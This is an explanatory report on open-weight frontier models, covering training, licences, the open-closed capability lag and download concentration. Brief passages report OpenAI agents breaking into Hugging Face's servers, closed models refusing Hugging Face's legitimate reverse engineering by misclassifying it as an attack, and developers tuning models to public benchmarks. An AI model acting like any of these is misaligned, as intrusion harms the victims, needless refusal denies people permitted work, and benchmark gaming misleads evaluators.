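# Open-weight frontier models: who builds them, who pays, and what publishing the weights does to safety

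## What open-weight frontier models are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all released the weights of language models. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers under its developer's control, and customers send the model text and receive its replies over the internet.

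The frontier is the highest capability that any model, open or closed, has reached at a given date. The best closed models are usually ahead, so "open-weight frontier model" is a slightly loose name for the strongest open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the closed models' lead at less than one year on prominent benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put it at several months. The time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it is usually called the open-closed lag.

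### How training produces the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a likely one, appends it and starts again. The weights are the numbers used in that computation. DeepSeek stresses in its public account of how its models work that they calculate their output and do not retrieve passages from a store of documents.

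Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the model text, compares its prediction for each next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This first and longest stage is called pretraining. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to answer a user's questions.

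Later training turns the base model into an assistant. DeepSeek first trained V3 on 1.5 million examples of requests with suitable answers. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a group of answers to one question, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and an update makes the better answers more likely. For maths problems with a definite solution, a simple rule checks the final answer. For programming problems, the scorer runs the code against test cases, and for open-ended requests, a second model, called the reward model, scores the answers. The update depends on each answer's advantage relative to its group, A = (r − m) / s, where r is the answer's reward, m is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the wrong ones get 0, the right answers have an advantage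 of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

Pretraining takes far more computation than the later training. Of the 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) that DeepSeek counted for V3, pretraining took 2.664 million and the later training about 5,000, or roughly 0.2 per cent. Most of the remainder went into teaching the model to handle longer texts. These proportions are for one model, and the count leaves out earlier research and experiments. Still, the difference explains much of the appeal of a published model, because whoever downloads it doesn't have to pay for pretraining.

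Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own style of clinical notes, using a tiny fraction of the computing that pretraining took. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually to give a smaller or cheaper model some of a stronger one's ability. Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick and Scout from Behemoth, a two-trillion-parameter model that was still in training, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Releases New Llama 4 AI Models With Multimodal Design* (2025).

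DeepSeek used distillation between its own models. An internal version of its reasoning model, R1, generated the maths, coding and logic answers used to train V3 in its later stages, and DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3's base model. Distillation can also happen unintentionally. In a statement in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, an audit by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but denied including such text on purpose.

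### Total and active parameters

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, which for practical purposes means its number of weights. Many recent models have two parameter counts, total and active. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 per cent, for any one token. These 37 billion are its active parameters, and the selection varies from token to token.

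The design behind this is called a mixture of experts. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 61 of them in V3. An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight in every layer for each token. In all but the first three of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of weights with 257 small ones, called experts. One, the shared expert, processes every token, and a router chooses eight of the other 256 for each token.

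At each layer, the router compares the token's current representation, a list of numbers *u*, with a learned list *e_i* of the same length for each expert *i*. It computes an affinity, sigmoid(*u* · *e_i*), which lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the two lists align. It keeps the eight experts with the highest affinities, rescales those eight values so that they sum to 1, and mixes the experts' outputs in these proportions. Without correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek added a small bias to each expert's affinity when the router chooses, lowering it after every training step for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones. The mixing proportions still come from the original affinities.

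Computation per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3, so V3 needs far less computation. Memory depends on the total number of parameters, because the next token may use any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

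In DeepSeek's own tests, the V3 base model beat the Llama model on most benchmarks, scoring 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems, but lost on some reading comprehension tests. The models also differed in their training data, so the architecture may not account for the whole gain. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, connects the design's popularity in China with American export controls on advanced chips, which make efficiency unusually valuable there.

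### What a downloaded model permits

A customer of a closed service can send requests and, if the developer offers it, pay to fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. The developer can record those requests, filter them, replace the model with a newer version or close the account. It can do none of this to someone running a downloaded copy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) identifies five properties that distinguish open models: broader access, greater customisability, local adaptation and use, the developer's inability to withdraw the model once it is released, and the difficulty of monitoring its use.

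Enthusiasts talk most about local use. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members valued privacy, offline access and a model that stays the same until they choose to change it. One used a local model in therapy work, where patients' confidences could not go to an outside company. Others liked paying once for hardware and then experimenting without usage fees. Members also conceded that open models generally lagged behind proprietary ones, and that a data centre is often more efficient than a home machine for heavy workloads. Hobbyists on a forum are a poor sample of all users, but their concessions are more credible because they have good reason to favour open models.

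Many users of open-weight models rent access from a cloud company that hosts the weights instead of downloading them. They can choose between suppliers, but they don't get the privacy of running the model on their own hardware.

Anyone who has a model's weights can change what it refuses to do. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models for its investigation. Closed models had blocked the reverse engineering it needed because they misclassified it as an attack, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Access to the weights also lets malicious users remove refusals. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw after release can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

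### Open weights and open source

Developers often describe open-weight models as "open source", a term from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and share the code from which a program is built. Whether a set of weights can qualify was unsettled until October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition for software, announced one for AI. (Brockmeier (2024), in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, dates the announcement to 28 October and describes the definition as somewhat controversial.)

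Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an AI system is open source only if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply what a skilled person needs to modify it properly: the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for that person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same conditions apply to calling the weights alone "open source weights".

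Most open-weight models fall short of the Open Source AI Definition. DeepSeek calls its models open source and publishes weights, code for running them and long technical reports. But Stanford CRFM gave it no credit for disclosing its main public datasets, the name of its web crawler or the sources of its licensed data. DeepSeek says V3's base model learned from web pages and e-books, which is far from a complete description. When volunteers tried out the new definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, according to the Open Source Initiative's explanation of *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. The Initiative adds that these results are not certifications.

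Some critics find even this standard too weak, because it does not require developers to publish their training data. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, argues that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets it stay secret makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data, and that privacy and copyright law often forbid sharing it, so under a stricter rule medical AI could hardly ever be open source. This answer is reasonable for hospital records but less convincing for a developer that could describe its data and prefers not to, though such a developer fails the Initiative's test too. Both Schneier and the Initiative hold that publishing the weights is not enough to make a model open source.

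### Permissive and custom licences

The licence determines what a downloader may lawfully do. DeepSeek now uses the MIT License, which is a few sentences long and was originally written for software. *The MIT License*, in the Open Source Initiative's copy, lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, sublicense and sell the material, as long as the copyright and permission notice stays with it. The author gives no warranty and accepts no liability. Alibaba chose Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, for its Qwen3 models.

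Meta wrote its own. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) also allows free use, modification and redistribution, but with conditions:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4's release needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse.
- Anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, must display the words "Built with Llama".
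- A published model that someone has trained or improved with Llama, or merely with Llama's outputs, must have a name beginning with "Llama". The rule thus extends to distillation.
- Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and those who breach the agreement may lose the licence and have to delete their copies.

The user threshold applies to user numbers in a single month, so it covers Meta's largest existing rivals but not a start-up that passes it later. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative argued that the equivalent terms for Llama 3 discriminate between users and restrict how people may use the model. It also complained that Meta had shut out users in the European Union.

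It is uncertain how binding any such condition is. The Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers model parameters, and a duty to delete is hard to enforce against someone running a private copy. Custom terms probably restrain large companies, which have lawyers and reputations, much more than anonymous users. Chinese developers have moved towards permissive terms. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba restricted some of its Qwen2.5 models to research and that DeepSeek's original terms for V3 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. The companies released the successors to these models in 2025, Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and R1 under MIT.

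### From Llama to DeepSeek

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 for research only, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, and opened Llama 2 to most commercial users that July. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the license's 700-million-user clause seemed inconsistent with Meta's talk of open source. Many Chinese laboratories, hurrying to respond to ChatGPT, built their early models on Llama or its architecture, but they did not depend on it for long. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1. Its capability and efficiency startled investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Baidu, whose chief executive had championed closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models that June, and OpenAI then released its first open-weight models since 2019. In September Alibaba's Qwen overtook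 Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. As of 4 December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Such rankings can be gamed, but gaming alone is unlikely to explain so wide a margin.

The lead in open-weight models passed from one American company to a group of Chinese ones in less than three years. All of these companies spend heavily on models, then give away the weights and cannot take them back. This raises questions about who builds the models, how the source of the money shapes the work, and how publishing the weights affects safety.

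## Who releases the strongest open models

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking that both Anthropic and Google cite, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI, with a score of 46. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed with 32 each, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The best closed models scored much higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

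A 19-point gap seems large for models that researchers usually place about four months behind the frontier, but how the index works explains part of it.

### How Artificial Analysis scores a model

The company Artificial Analysis runs models from all developers through the same tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version of the index, 5.0.1, as a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, the model has to make 132 changes to real open-source programs, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 difficult questions, which the model must answer without a search engine or other tools.

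The index is a weighted sum of test scores, and HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 37 per cent on it, and Claude Opus 5.5, the leader when the current tests were introduced, scores 68 per cent. That 31-point difference accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points that separated the two models on the index, or about a quarter.

One test, AA-Briefcase, does not produce a percentage score. Models complete 91 office tasks, and AI judges compare the results in pairs to produce an Elo rating, the type of score used in chess. Artificial Analysis converts this rating, E, into a fraction with the formula (E − 500) / 2000, limited to values between 0 and 1. It fixes GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, at an Elo of 1000, which gives a fraction of 0.25 and, at the test's weight of 15 per cent, 3.75 index points. The judges are all closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial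 Analysis uses several of them to limit the effect of any judge's bias towards models from its own developer, but no Chinese developer has a model on the panel.

Artificial Analysis replaces many of its tests every few months, and scores from different versions are not comparable. In September 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open-weight models with 46.3 points, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44, according to Xiaomi figures reported by SiliconANGLE. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, in which private questions or hidden answers account for 60 per cent of the weighting. Opus 5.5 again scored 58, but GLM-5.3 fell to 32, so its distance from the leader doubled from 13 points to 26 although neither developer had released a new model. IT之家 reported that 32 was the highest score for any open-weight model at that date, so MiMo-V2.6-Pro must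 have scored 32 or less, unless Artificial Analysis had not yet retested it.

### The leading models and their licences

Developers often sell access to a new model before they publish its weights, and some announce a model as "open" when they have only promised the weights. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot opened paid access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and put the weights on Hugging Face in early November. Mistral showed a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

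MiniMax launched MiniMax M4 on 3 December as a paid service, and ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026) found no downloadable version the next day. Z.ai has not yet released the weights of its newest model, GLM-5.4, either. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* notes that Z.ai promises to release them once it has finished strengthening the model's security but has given no date.

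The table is current as of 4 December 2026. The index version is in brackets after each score, and a dash means no figure is given.

| Model | Developer and country | Weights published | Parameters, total / active | Licence | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Early November 2026 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Moonshot's own, with conditions for large businesses | 46 (v5) |
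| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | By 28 October 2026 | – | MIT | 32 (v5) |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Late August 2026 | 744 billion / 40 billion | Z.ai's own, with a security review for the largest hosts | 32 (v5), 45 (v4.3) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | September 2026 | – | – | 46.3 (v4.3) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July or August 2026 | 2.8 trillion / – | – | 44 (v4.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | April 2026 | – | MIT | 44 (v4.1) |
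| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI, France | 29 October 2026 | 1.05 trillion / 52 billion | Mistral's own, adapted from MIT | – |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines, United States | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion / – | Apache 2.0 | – |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax, China | Not published | – / 66 billion | – | – |

Open-weight models have grown quickly. DeepSeek's V4 was the largest to date when it came out in April, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Three months later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and later published its weights, a technical report and parts of the software used to run it, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro has about four times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3 had in December 2024, but uses only 2.8 times as many per token. It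 uses 3.7 per cent of its parameters for each token, against 5.5 per cent for V3. Mistral Large 4 activates four of its 128 experts, plus one shared expert, at each step.

Larger open models do not always rank higher. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, noted that Artificial Analysis placed V4 Flash, from DeepSeek's cheaper line, above the 428-billion-parameter MiniMax M3. In October, the newer V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest of any model with published weights and above the 25.7 per cent scored by Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

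Licences have become stricter. In 2025 Chinese developers were moving towards permissive terms, and as late as mid-2026 AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* could describe permissive licensing as the default and Meta's Llama as the only exception among the major laboratories. Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral have since attached conditions, mostly for companies that host the model and sell access to it:

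- Z.ai abandoned the MIT License for GLM-5.3 and requires a security review of hosts with revenue above $10 billion, Xataka reports. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) warns readers not to treat the result as an ordinary open-source licence.
- Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any company that offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.
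- Mistral requires a commercial licence from anyone who sells access to Mistral Large 4. A company that only builds the model into its own tools does not need one, as menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* explains.

These terms matter little to a researcher or hobbyist, but they give the developer some control over cloud companies, which compete with it for paying customers.

All the open-weight models with a score in the table are Chinese. Mistral claims that its model scores highest among Western open-weight models but ranks it behind open models from China. Other Chinese companies are close behind the leaders or have not yet shown how capable their models are. Artificial Analysis' *Unabhängige Analyse von KI* lists Tencent's Hy4 among the models it evaluated on 4 November, but the list includes closed models, so it does not establish that Tencent has published the weights. Alibaba,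 which has withheld the weights of its flagship, released those of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in the first days of December, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

American developers mostly publish smaller models. Thinking Machines is a partial exception, since its Inkling model has 975 billion parameters and handles several kinds of input, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Inkling's small successor, Inkling 2 Mini, scored 20 on the index in November. People can run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super locally at a reasonable cost. Meta released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The Hindustan Times reported that Meta also released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

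### How researchers measure the open-closed lag

Researchers use the open-closed lag to measure how long open-weight developers take to catch up, because index points only show the order of the models. To calculate the lag, they find the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model and subtract the closed model's release date from the open-weight model's.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many benchmarks, but few models have been tested on all of them. Epoch therefore assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly sigmoid(a(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all these values together, which puts models tested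 on different benchmarks on one scale. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the first closed model to reach an ECI of 150. If a developer had released an open-weight model with the same score in December 2025, the lag would have been four months.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, applies the same method to the Artificial Analysis index to calculate lags for actual models. DeepSeek-V3, released in late December 2024, matched Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released in early March that year, a lag of 9.8 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GLM-5.2, released a little later, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

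Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at about three months from January 2023 to October 2025. A May analysis by Epoch's Edwards and Emberson puts it at four months since January 2026. The earlier average covers the month in which DeepSeek-V3 was almost ten months behind on the other index. The average can evidently hide large swings, and the measured lag may depend as much on the choice of benchmarks as on the models.

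Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 14 to 15 points a year, or 4.7 to 5 points every four months. But it also reports an average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An 8-point gain would take between six and seven months at that rate.

A likely reason for the difference is that the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose that closed developers release models with scores of 150, 155 and 160 at four-month intervals, which is 15 points a year. On the day of the third release, an open-weight model appears with 151. The first closed model to reach 151 was the one with 155, so the lag is four months. But the open-weight model is 9 points below the current leader. The lag is short because the model that first passed 151 did so with 4 points to spare. A figure in months therefore tends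 to flatter open-weight models compared with a figure in points, if both come from the same data. (The rate of 14 to 15 points holds only for the ECI. It can't convert the 19 points on the Artificial Analysis index into months.)

Later estimates are close to Epoch's. AI Central cites June data from Epoch that still showed a lag of about four months. In September Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated the lag at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

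Mozilla also calculates that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the open-weight models' 4.4-month lag equals 0.8 of a doubling for the closed models. The open-weight models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 of a doubling, each month, and would catch up in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. Trends fitted to a few models are weak support for this projection. Evidence since September points the other way, and on the Artificial Analysis index the best closed model's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 12 points in late October to 19 in November. None of the estimates in months includes Kimi K3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5.2.

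Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, estimates a much longer lag. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, written early in 2026, he puts it at 6 to 18 months throughout the history of open models. He offers this as a judgement, without a calculation. He thinks public benchmarks miss many of the closed models' most impressive gains, and he expects the gap to grow. He also thinks distillation is becoming harder. Rivals can copy the complete answers of a model that answers questions, but a model that carries out long tasks gets its skill from training environments and prompts that its developer can keep hidden.

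### What the lag can miss

Developers can tune a model to the benchmarks on which people will judge it. Lambert believes that open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, and the changes to the Artificial Analysis index fit his suspicion. In April 2026 the best open-weight models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5, with 54 against 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June, under version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 55 points and the best open-weight models 44. Kimi K2.6 had lost 11 points between the two versions and GPT-5.5 only 5. In October it happened again: the change from version 4.3 to version 5 widened the leader's margin over the best open model from 3 points to 12. (These figures must already include Kimi K3.1 Pro, since MiMo-V2.6-Pro had been nearly 12 points behind in September.)

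IT之家 concludes that private questions removed the gains developers had made by optimising for public ones. This is plausible, but scores also bunch together when most good models get most of a test right, and a harder test would spread them out again even if no developer had optimised for the public questions. Version 5 both made more of the questions private and gave more weight to long practical tasks, so the change in scores can't show how much each contributed.

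The results on HLE-Diamond suggest that leaked questions don't explain everything. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 70 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.7 per cent. On HLE-Diamond, without tools, Kimi scores barely more than half as much as Opus. Artificial Analysis does not class HLE-Diamond as a private test, so the lack of tools and the selection of questions explain Kimi's poor result there better than secret questions do.

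Self-reported scores need similar caution, more because developers choose which tests to publish and under what conditions than because they inflate the results. Moonshot reported 65.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work through a computer's command line. This is slightly below the 67 that Artificial Analysis measured, which was the highest score of any model it tested. MiniMax describes M4 as competitive with other Chinese and open models in programming, finance and several other fields. The independent evaluator Vals AI placed it 15th of 45 models in its general ranking, with 61.65 per cent.

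The four-month lag is counted from a closed model's release, but the developer has had the model for some time by then and may never offer it to everyone. In June, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index while it was unavailable to customers. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing, to approved security customers. The lag would be longer if it were measured from the day a closed developer first had a given capability, but outsiders can't determine how much longer.

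The date for the open model is uncertain too, because a model can be tested before its weights are published. Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, when only Moonshot could run it. Mistral published its weights 23 days after the preview, and Z.ai took about two weeks with GLM-5.3. These delays are short, but half a month adds noticeably to a four-month lag. They could become much longer if more developers do as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4 and set no date for releasing the weights. The publication date of the weights is the relevant one for assessing what people can do with a downloaded model.

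The four-month lag is also measured on models running on their hosts' large clusters. Mozilla gives an index score of 52.6 for the best open-weight model that fits on one server and 40 for the best on a single graphics processor. Tom's Hardware puts those scores 10 and 23 points below the top, a larger gap than four months suggests. A company with one server may download Kimi K3 but can't run the version that appears in the rankings.

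Results also vary widely between tasks, which a single average doesn't show. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scores only 34 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 63 per cent. For open-ended conversation, Tunguz finds from Chatbot Arena votes that open-weight and closed models were about level for almost a year after DeepSeek's R1, until closed models moved ahead in 2026. Voters reward pleasing answers, which may have little to do with scientific or programming ability.

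The average lag is a poor guide to safety, because a model could be a year behind the frontier in science but level with it in breaking into computers. The UK AI Security Institute measures the lag on cyber tasks separately. TechNode reports that DeepSeek's new policy on releasing weights compares each model with the strongest open-weight and frontier models separately for each area of risk, so the same model can fall into a low tier for biology and a high one for cyberattacks.

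## How downloads and use are spread across developers

Moonshot AI makes the highest-scoring open-weight model but accounts for a small share of downloads. Alibaba's Qwen models had about two billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, roughly 55 times as many as Moonshot's, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. A claim that a few developers dominate open models therefore means little without a stated measure, such as capability, downloads, derived models or tokens processed.

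### Two measures of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. If four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and *n* equal firms score 10,000/*n*, so this market is as concentrated as one with about 3.3 equal firms. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so the leader contributes more than half of the index with 40 per cent of the market. Some researchers write the shares as fractions, which turns 3,000 into 0.3.

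The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all participants. It is 0 when everyone has the same share and approaches 1 when one participant has everything. The four developers have a Gini of 0.25. If 96 more developers join the market and attract almost no downloads, the HHI stays at about 3,000 but the Gini rises to 0.97.

About 85.6 per cent of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of models account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. The last two figures imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.977. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, calculated only about 0.78 in July 2026 because his sample included only the 3,000 most downloaded models. The HHI is a better guide to whether a few developers dominate, since unused models barely affect it.

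### Five years of downloads

The most detailed study of downloads is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues. Four of its nine authors work for Hugging Face, and it draws on the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 of the platform's 1.88 million models, which account for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6 per cent of all downloads. For 2,875 of the most popular models, paid annotators also recorded details such as architecture and training data.

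Raw download counts are misleading because software often fetches models automatically. vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small, old model called OPT-125M during routine testing, though hardly anyone uses that model. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per model per day. In their main analysis, they also ignored downloads of any model more than a year old. For some results, they credited modified models to the developer of the original.

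Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, and the hundred largest developers had over 90 per cent. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights, then appeared, and thousands of hobbyists adapted it to particular artistic styles. The share of downloads held by developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 per cent to more than 50 per cent, and by 2025 the three American companies had only a marginal share. The table gives each type of developer's percentage of downloads among the most popular models.

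| Type of developer | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Online communities | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Non-profits | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

The HHI was highest in 2021. Longpre and colleagues probably swapped the two starting values they give, about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers. An HHI cannot exceed the largest share, so 0.6 would require one developer to have at least 60 per cent of downloads, but the three leaders together had no more than that. A value of 0.6 does fit the countries, because the United States had over 60 per cent. If 0.3 is the figure for developers, they were as concentrated in 2021 as the four in the example above.

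Concentration began to rise again in 2025, mostly because of two Chinese developers. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent of downloads and Qwen 4.6 per cent. China's total share, 17.1 per cent, passed America's 15.8 per cent for the first time. The largest account was lmstudio-community, with 16.4 per cent. It repackages other developers' models rather than training base models. It often does this by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Lmstudio-community and two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, together had over 22 per cent of recent downloads.

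Concentration has recovered, but from a low level. The shares of the ten largest accounts put the HHI for these recent models between about 460 and 570, equivalent to roughly 20 developers with equal shares. Crediting repackaged models to their original developers could raise the index, but only to about 1,000 even if every download from the three repackagers belonged to Qwen.

A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, submitted to a journal, replaces "economic power" with "usage share" and warns against treating downloads as a measure of commercial value or geopolitical strength. It also tests alternatives to the one-year limit. With a six-month limit, concentration still falls and then rises in 2025. With no limit, old models that software fetches automatically make up much of the total. The logs still leave out models that developers have since deleted, and the paper still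 assigns no country to unaffiliated users, who account for a third of recent downloads.

### How large China's share is

Other counts of the same platform give China a much larger share. The Decoder, using the public dashboard that accompanies the study, reports 44.2 per cent for China and 27.9 per cent for the United States in 2025. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found over 45 per cent for China from the same dashboard. Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) put the Chinese share at 41 per cent over the preceding year.

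Repeated downloads are probably the main reason the two counts differ. The dashboard relies on public figures, which are less precise than the internal logs used in the study and don't remove duplicates in the same way. If a company's servers fetch a model a hundred times a day, that adds a hundred to the dashboard's count but only one to the study's. The dashboard shows 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models in 2025 alone, more than the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted for all countries in five years. The periods also differ, since the study ends in August 2025. China leads in both, but its share is 8 per cent larger than the American share in the study and 58 per cent larger on the dashboard.

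### Small models dominate downloads

Most downloads are of models much smaller than frontier models. In an August 2026 analysis of its own platform, Hugging Face found that models with fewer than one billion parameters accounted for 83 per cent of all-time downloads and models with more than 100 billion for about 1 per cent. TheCUBE Research notes that the 83 per cent covers only models whose publishers declare a parameter count. An earlier count by a Hugging Face community member, limited to the 50 most downloaded accounts, gave a higher share, 92.48 per cent.

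Many of these small models don't write text. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model, turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find other sentences with a similar meaning. Years after its release, it had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. In Friedman's sample, text-generation models made up only 17.6 per cent of downloads, and only one was among the ten most downloaded models. No model from 2026 made Hugging Face's top 25 by downloads, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Only one model was in the top 25 for both downloads and likes from users.

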